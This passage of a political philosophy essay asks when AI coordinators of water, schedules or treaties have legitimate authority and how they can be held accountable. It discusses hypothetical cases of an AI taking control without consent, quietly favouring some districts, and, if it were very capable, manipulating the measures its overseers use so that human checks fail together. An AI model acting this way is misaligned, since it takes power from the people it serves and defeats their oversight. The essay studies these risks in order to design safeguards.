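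Simmons objects that a state could annex part of its neighbour and then govern it justly. The state would achieve all the urgent ends, but most people would still think it had no right to be there. The equivalent would be an AI company that took over a district's hospitals without asking and ran them well. Functionalists reply that real annexations nearly always bring injustice and often violence, which may explain why people reject even the imaginary one. They could add that if the hospitals were already working properly, the takeover was unnecessary.

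The philosopher Anna Stilz takes a position between these two. She thinks that political institutions should in some way reflect the judgments and priorities of the people they govern, but that a government may override dissenters who refuse to acknowledge what basic justice requires. Her view would probably let the AI use beds that the north was withholding out of spite. Overriding the north would be much harder to justify if it was willing to share its beds but wanted doctors to assign them.

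Even if the AI is permitted to assign the beds, it doesn't follow that everyone has a duty to follow its instructions. One household that ignores quarantine rules, for instance, may make no noticeable difference to an epidemic. The philosopher Christopher Wellman answers, much as Finnis did in the case of the farmer, that fairness requires people who benefit from a reasonably just joint effort to do their share.

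Nozick objected with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining the whole community over a loudspeaker. He denied that everyone who had enjoyed listening would have a duty to take a turn, because such a duty would require them to have accepted the benefit in some sense, and they had merely been within earshot. Functionalists reply that people can live well without the loudspeaker but not without the benefits of an indispensable scheme, so those who benefit from such a scheme owe their share whether they accepted it or not. A coordinator that organised street concerts couldn't bill everyone who heard the music, but one that kept cholera out of the water would have a better claim to payment from everyone who drank it.

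Simmons also replies that people may support the same end in other ways. Everyone may have reason to help protect human rights, but Amnesty International can't demand dues from people who never joined, because they could give to another organisation instead. Similarly, if the AI's drought plan asks the north to limit garden watering, the north could repair its leaking pipes instead and leave just as much water in the reservoir. It wouldn't be taking advantage of the other districts, and they would have no obvious reason to insist on the AI's way of saving.

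Functionalists answer that some ends, such as allocating hospital beds, require a single coordinated response. If two coordinators each assign patients to the same 10 beds, 20 patients may arrive. So the case for overriding a refusal is stronger for allocating beds than for saving water, even when both are urgent.

A functionalist who accepts this case thinks the AI has authority over the northern council. She would have to show that the beds need a single coordinator and that the AI's way of assigning them is reasonably just. She couldn't also defend the result with premise 3, because the council said no.

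### Trust without consent

Simmons warns against confusing two senses of "consent", an attitude of approval and an act that gives somebody a right. The attitude can exist without the act. A patient may think her surgeon is the best in the country and still not have agreed to an operation. Similarly, an operator might point out that people trust AI, sometimes more than they trust their governments, but people can trust an AI without having consented to let it coordinate them.

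Such an operator might cite figures from the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives and that 37% think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

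Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in the fourth round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. This is different from finding that 58% trusted their chatbot more than elected officials. The two figures mean that at least 30% trusted the chatbot and not the officials, but they don't show how many trusted the chatbot more. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds and puts the share who trusted their chatbot at 50%. Chatbots come out ahead of politicians on either reading of the 58%, though perhaps by different margins.

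The participants don't represent the world very closely either. Hadfield (2026) scored how closely the samples from seven rounds matched the world's population, and they reached only about 43% of the highest score possible for samples of their size.

In a later round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries more directly about handing over decisions. Again, 36.6% agreed that AI could decide better for them than their representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. So at most about a tenth of those who thought AI could decide better most wanted it to decide for them. About two-thirds said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate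 than humans. The participants were mostly young and all had reliable internet access, so other people might answer differently.

People may also trust a chatbot without trusting the company behind it. In the summary of the seven rounds, 55% trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. A council that trusted the AI but not its operator might follow the AI's forecasts and still refuse to let the operator change the model without a vote.

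## What accountability a coordinator would owe

A council that consents to the reservoir AI in January still needs a way to find out in August whether the AI has kept to the agreed terms, and to act if it hasn't. Consent alone doesn't provide this, because people give it before they know how things will turn out.

### Answering to someone who can act

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens complains that people use "accountability" for almost any quality they approve of in a government. He defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be one person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

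Under this definition, the reservoir AI's operator is accountable when it has to tell the councils' water committee why the north got the night turn, answer the committee's questions and risk losing its contract. Several other useful arrangements don't meet the definition. Publishing every pumping decision on a website is transparency, but nobody has to read the website and the operator doesn't have to reply to anyone who does. Holding workshops before designing next year's timetable is participation, which comes before a decision, whereas accountability mostly comes afterwards. A council's power to order the AI to stop pumping is control, which the council can use without hearing any explanation.

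The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum needn't impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to punish it. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

Several forums may also judge an actor by different criteria, which he calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor might praise the AI for pumping at night, when electricity is cheap, while residents complain about the noise.

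### What power is for, how people use it and who holds it

Lazar asks what someone's power achieves, how they use it and whether they are the right person to hold it. Good answers to the first two questions don't settle the third. Even if the AI shared out water in a way everyone considered fair, and its operator followed published rules and corrected every mistake, the residents could still ask who put that company in charge. Lazar accepts that in a grave emergency unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve something urgent, but thinks such cases should be rare.

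His example is the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Facebook set up to review its decisions about what people may post. Lazar thinks the Board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But Facebook alone decided to create the Board, so in his view the Board has no authority to govern. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly argues that such a body can help to legitimate how a platform moderates speech, but cannot justify why the platform should have that power at all.

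Citizens can change the laws that establish their courts, even though most courts were created long before today's litigants were born. Facebook's users have no such power over the Board's charter. An appeals panel that the reservoir AI's operator appointed would have the same defect, however fair its members were. The councils could avoid this by setting up the panel themselves.

For the question of how people use power, Lazar identifies five values that underlie familiar legal procedures. At the reservoir they might work like this:

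- Authorship: the councils can influence the rule for sharing water before the AI applies it.
- Transparency: anyone can find out what the rule is and who applies it.
- Consistency: two farms that waste the same amount of water lose the same amount of money.
- Accountability: whoever misapplies the rule has to answer for it.
- Resistibility: if everything else fails, people have a reasonable chance to refuse.

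Law provides some of this as a by-product, which Lazar calls an "accidental virtue". Law has to be public to work, and people who break it can do so openly and invite others to join them. He compares this to insurance, where lucky customers subsidise unlucky ones because insurers can't predict who will be unlucky. If genetic tests let insurers predict illness, that fairness would disappear unless somebody deliberately restored it. Similarly, software that blocks unwanted actions, as in Pre-Emptopolis, works even on people who don't know the rules, so its designers have to add publicity and a means of resistance deliberately.

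At the reservoir, resisting could be as simple as a council opening a valve by hand when a warehouse is on fire. A council could also use that valve to cheat in a drought. A seal that breaks when the valve is opened would help, because the council could act at once but would have to explain itself afterwards. An unbroken seal would also be some evidence that the council accepts its allowance. Lazar argues more generally that when people could resist and don't, they show at least a minimal endorsement of whoever governs them.

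### A standard for bodies that coordinate states

International institutions such as the World Trade Organization resemble AI coordinators in some ways. They help their members act together and have no army, but members can lose a great deal by leaving. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask what would give such a body the right to rule, which they define as making rules and rewarding compliance or penalizing noncompliance.

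They think a rule about which side of the road to drive on raises no question of legitimacy, because it only coordinates drivers, who are unlikely to disagree about the choice of side. This supports the case for exempting an AI that only coordinates people in this way. But global institutions are different, because countries may agree that they need a body to regulate trade and still disagree about which one, just as the three councils agree that they need a drought plan but disagree about the baseline.

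Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards. The consent of all states isn't enough, because many states are themselves illegitimate and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is a better standard, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But a weak democracy may join only because staying out would hurt it too much, and voters have little influence over what distant officials do. Worldwide democracy isn't feasible, because there is no world public and no institutions through which one could govern.

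They therefore add three conditions:

- Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution doesn't persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit means that it provides something people couldn't otherwise get. A much better alternative counts against it if people could switch without excessive cost.
- Institutional integrity means that its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. The United Nations failed in this respect when it let Iraq sell oil to buy food in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's regime and its associates.

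An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these conditions it meets and the better it meets them. Outsiders can seldom check the conditions directly, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. If an institution keeps refusing to release the information outsiders need, they may presume it is illegitimate, just as a buyer would suspect a used car that the seller won't let a mechanic inspect. Independent groups that each hold a few facts can also keep insiders honest, because insiders can't predict when someone will combine those facts.

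The openness has to extend to the terms of accountability, including whom the AI answers to. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. The reservoir AI could likewise be fully accountable to the three councils while ignoring the villages downstream. The villages need enough information to argue that the AI should answer to them too.

This standard may suit an AI coordinator better than one made for states. Buchanan and Keohane point out that theories of state legitimacy typically assume a body that claims the right to have all its rules obeyed, to use force and to exclude rivals. Most coordinators claim none of these rights. Under such a theory, a coordinator either looks illegitimate whatever it does or falls outside the theory. *Theories of normative legitimacy beyond the state* (2025) describes a similar problem and recommends deriving the criteria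 from the kind of authority a body actually has. The standard also suits a coordinator whose users live in many countries and share no parliament.

This standard is too lenient in two respects. Buchanan and Keohane settle for less than democracy partly because no global democracy exists, but the valley already has elected councils, so that reason doesn't apply to the reservoir AI's operator. The standard's comparative benefit condition is also too easy to meet when people can't easily leave a coordinator. In the earlier example of two rival coordinators, everyone would get 18 instead of 15 if they all moved to the better one. If moving reduces each user's payoff by 4, they would get only 14, so the better coordinator is no longer a worthwhile alternative and the worse one meets the condition. An operator could therefore protect its legitimacy by making its records hard to transfer. To prevent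 this, the comparison should leave out any losses from switching that the operator created.

### Contestation and authorisation

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to an operator that the councils can't overrule, even if it returned every deposit. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that no one has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life, whether or not they use it. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), the test is whether the people under a power can effectively contest and constrain it.

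This differs from Lazar's demand that power come from the community through democratic procedures. If the valley's residents vote to let the operator run the reservoir for ten years with no appeals, it has democratic authorisation, but nobody can contest what it does. If the operator instead took over without asking anyone, but a local court can quickly reverse any of its decisions, residents can contest those decisions even though they never authorised the operator to make them. Buchanan and Keohane might tolerate the second arrangement for a while if the taps would otherwise run dry, since they allow exceptions when the alternatives are grim and the institution is able and willing to improve. In ordinary times a powerful coordinator should meet both demands. A vote every ten years gives little protection to a farm that loses its deposit in the second year, and a court that corrects individual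 decisions doesn't give residents a say in the rules.

For contestation to be effective, Abiri says, people need an easy way to challenge a decision, and impartial reviewers must reconsider it by a published deadline, with access to the records and the power to put things right. If the reviewers miss the deadline, their silence shouldn't count as a refusal. He warns that organisations can gain trust from appeals that change nothing. One remedy is a public register of appeals and their results. Residents could then see, for example, if a panel had heard 200 appeals and upheld none, and ask why.

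### Who answers for an AI?

Suppose the northern district gets the night turn four years running, and it turns out the AI has been favouring larger districts. The developer updated the model without testing for this. The operator told the AI to be fair without defining fairness, and the councils signed the contract without asking what "fair" meant. Each can blame the others, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

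The AI could meet part of his definition of accountability, since it can explain a decision and take questions. But its explanation may not describe how it actually reached the decision, and it is hard to say what would count as a consequence for the AI. Rost notes that there is no equivalent of dismissal for an agent that isn't a person. Switching the AI off or retraining it may fix the fault, but any penalty falls on the people who were using it or earning money from it. If only the AI were held accountable, everyone who had made a careless decision about it would avoid responsibility.

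The developer knows most about the model and can change it for everyone at once. *Building Political Superintelligence* points out that AI companies write, interpret and enforce their own published principles, and can rewrite them at any time. It also raises the question of what would happen if someone told an AI agent to file a complaint against the company that made its model. A developer should have to answer for defects in the model, but it may have thousands of customers and know nothing about the reservoir.

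The councils commissioned the system, so they have to answer to their residents for choosing and keeping it. This would make them an actor accountable to voters, as well as a forum that questions the operator.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation responsible as a whole, make its head answer for everyone, blame any member for what the group did, or judge each person by their own contribution. Judging each person separately is the fairest way to assign blame, but outsiders often can't find out who did what. They don't need to know this to hold the organisation responsible as a whole.

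A sensible arrangement for the reservoir would combine these two methods. The operator would have to answer to anyone the AI affects, and compensate them if necessary, without first establishing who was at fault. It could then recover the cost from the developer if the update caused the harm. The northern council wouldn't have to understand how the companies had divided the work, and the operator would have a reason to keep records of who had changed what.

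### Overseers who can't follow the reasoning

A forum also has to be able to judge the answers it gets. Rost considers what would happen if an AI were far more capable than any human institution across most of the work of government. In his hypothetical case, the AI has a limited mandate, such as resolving coordination failures or verifying compliance with treaties. People can override it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost assesses it on six dimensions:

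| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and a remedy needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself, answers questions and can face sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Fails, and a remedy needs new theory |
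| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Everything else keeps working if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

The four failures would occur however engineers built the system. Subsidiarity fails because legislatures give the AI more tasks when it does well, emergencies push it past its limits, and those limits are vague to begin with. Elected representatives might approve every transfer and still end up with little left to decide.

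Rost also argues that checks on such a system would fail together. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else. When one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. If three independent checks each miss one bad decision in five, only one in 125 gets past all three. But if all three depend on the same inadequate understanding of the AI, they may miss the same decisions, letting one in five through.

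A critic could say that the result follows from the definitions, since an AI beyond human understanding can't pass tests that require people to understand it. Rost replies that his framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. Those results show that the framework can distinguish between institutions, but they don't fully answer the objection about non-domination. By Pettit's standard, any uncontrolled capacity to interfere is domination, and the hypothetical AI is so capable that nobody could reliably control it. Lazar thinks that eliminating every possibility of interference is neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. By that measure, much depends on which systems the AI can control. An AI that plans brilliantly but can only print timetables has few ways to harm a council,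 although it might be very persuasive.

Another reply is that people can often judge results without following the reasoning behind them. Councillors who could not find the best of ten thousand pumping plans can still read a pressure gauge. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to matters where people can assess outcomes, which would also fit Raz's view that an authority can earn its position through its record. But a very capable AI might influence the measures people use to judge it, and some questions can't be settled by measurement, such as which baseline for water savings is fair. The councils could let the AI control the pressure in the pipe, but they should choose the baseline themselves.

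Several AIs could check one another, so that one failure wouldn't bring down the whole system. But AIs trained on similar data might share blind spots, and then the checks would fail together. Councils that want a second opinion should get it from a different developer, one that doesn't profit when the first AI keeps its contract.

Time limits help only if people can enforce them. Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost explains that this worked because a dictator lived among people who could watch him and punish him for staying on. An AI that its overseers don't understand wouldn't be under the same pressure.

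Today's coordinators are less capable than the AI in this case, but overseers can lack the expertise to judge even much simpler systems. A small council with no engineer on staff might already be unable to tell whether its pumping software works well.

### Requirements that rise with the risk

A coordinator with little power doesn't need all these protections. Abiri would reserve the strongest ones for systems that significantly affect people's speech, opportunities or legal position, and ask only for publication and registration from other systems. For a coordinator, the requirements should depend on how much people could lose, how much the result depends on the coordinator's choices, and how hard it is to leave.

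| Requirement | What it involves | Most important when |
|---|---|---|
| Published objectives | The operator states what the system is trying to achieve, and for whom | The coordinator has any discretion |
| Logs | The operator records the inputs, the options, the choice and the version of the model | People may later dispute a decision |
| Tests for steering | Outsiders check whether the coordinator shifts decisions | It makes many similar decisions |
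| Rival drafts | Somebody else can put forward a proposal | It makes a few large decisions |
| Appeal | People with the power to reverse a decision reconsider it | One decision can seriously harm someone |
| Expiry date | The mandate ends unless people renew it | Leaving is costly |
| A way to act without it | People keep an alternative in working order | Leaving is costly and the stakes are high |

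Tests for steering have to cover many decisions, as the charity study did, but the reservoir AI produces only one timetable a year. Even under a fair lottery, there is a one-in-nine chance that some district would get the night turn three years running.

Auditors could learn more by giving the AI 600 invented cases and shuffling the districts' names. If the names make no difference, the north should get the night turn in about 200 cases, and a number above 225 would be unlikely. If the north gets it in 260, the AI is treating the district's name as a reason. This test wouldn't catch the bias towards larger districts, because size is one of the facts of the case, which shuffling the names leaves unchanged. To catch that bias, the auditors would have to change the districts' populations as well.

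An expiry date on the coordinator's mandate isn't much use unless the councils can manage without the coordinator. If the pumps would stop on the day the mandate ended, the councils would renew it on almost any terms, just as voters accept a very high levy when the alternative is no levy at all. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create an institution, but this means little if leaving would do a state serious harm.

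These procedures also take time. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing. The essay therefore suggests requiring human approval for important steps, such as deploying a powerful new model, and relaxing that requirement for other steps.

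### A scheduler, a reservoir and a treaty

An AI that finds meeting times for an eight-person committee has little discretion. If it chooses badly, somebody has to get up early, and the members can go back to scheduling by email the same day. It is therefore enough to publish the AI's objective, such as "the earliest time that everyone can attend, or failing that, the time that most can". If one member keeps getting inconvenient times, she can complain to the person who set up the AI.

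The requirements would change if the committee used the same software to schedule votes. Suppose three of its eight members can't attend on Fridays. A proposal that all three oppose could pass by three to two on a Friday, even though it would lose by five to three in a full meeting. The software's choice of day would then determine the result. The committee could prevent this by letting absent members vote in writing, or by letting any two members ask for another date.

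The reservoir AI should be more accountable as its role grows. If it draws the timetable by lot, the operator should publish the method and let the councils watch the draw. Once it drafts drought plans, the councils need logs, tests of whether it is steering them, and the right to propose their own plans. If it holds deposits, a right of appeal is essential. When the AI reports that a district didn't save water, a panel appointed by the councils should be able to inspect the meter and overrule the AI within, say, 14 days. The money would stay in escrow until then, and the district would get it back if the panel missed the deadline. The villages downstream should be able to appeal too, even though they never signed anything.

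By the tenth year, with every pump in the valley relying on the AI, the councils would need all seven protections. A three-year mandate would give them regular chances to change the terms, and their annual week on the manual timetable would show that they could manage without the AI if they chose not to renew. They should also assign someone to track the growth of the AI's role, because it may expand through many small changes that never come to a vote.

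A treaty mediator has more discretion than either of these systems. Suppose two rival states have 900 and 600 missiles, and they ask an AI to hear both sides in confidence and draft a treaty. A limit of 500 each takes 400 missiles from the larger force and 100 from the smaller. Cutting both forces by a third takes 300 from the larger and 200 from the smaller. Both drafts remove 500 missiles, so the total is no basis for choosing between them, as with the two pumping plans. The governments should agree beforehand on what the AI should aim for, and each should be free to submit its own draft.

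Full publicity could ruin the talks. Buchanan and Keohane, who otherwise support a strong presumption of openness, cite evidence that negotiators take more aggressive positions when they are being watched. The AI could keep sealed logs that auditors from both states could inspect during the talks and the public could read some years later. The states would also have to decide where to keep the logs, since storing a copy in Virginia made SWIFT's records easier for the US Treasury to obtain.

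Before the treaty takes effect, either government can walk away and either legislature can refuse to ratify it, so people keep a good deal of control. The mediator's mandate should end when the governments sign. Neighbouring countries should also have a chance to object before ratification, in case the treaty moves missiles to their borders.

The states would take a much greater risk if they also let the AI decide whether one of them had cheated. A false accusation could restart the arms race, and neither state could safely ignore the finding. It would be better if the AI presented its evidence and inspectors from both sides reached the verdict. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit on a program that predicts reoffending. As Rost describes the ruling, the program could inform criminal sentences but not determine them. Such a limit matters only if the people deciding can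 form their own judgement, so both states would have to keep training inspectors who can read a satellite photograph without the AI's help.
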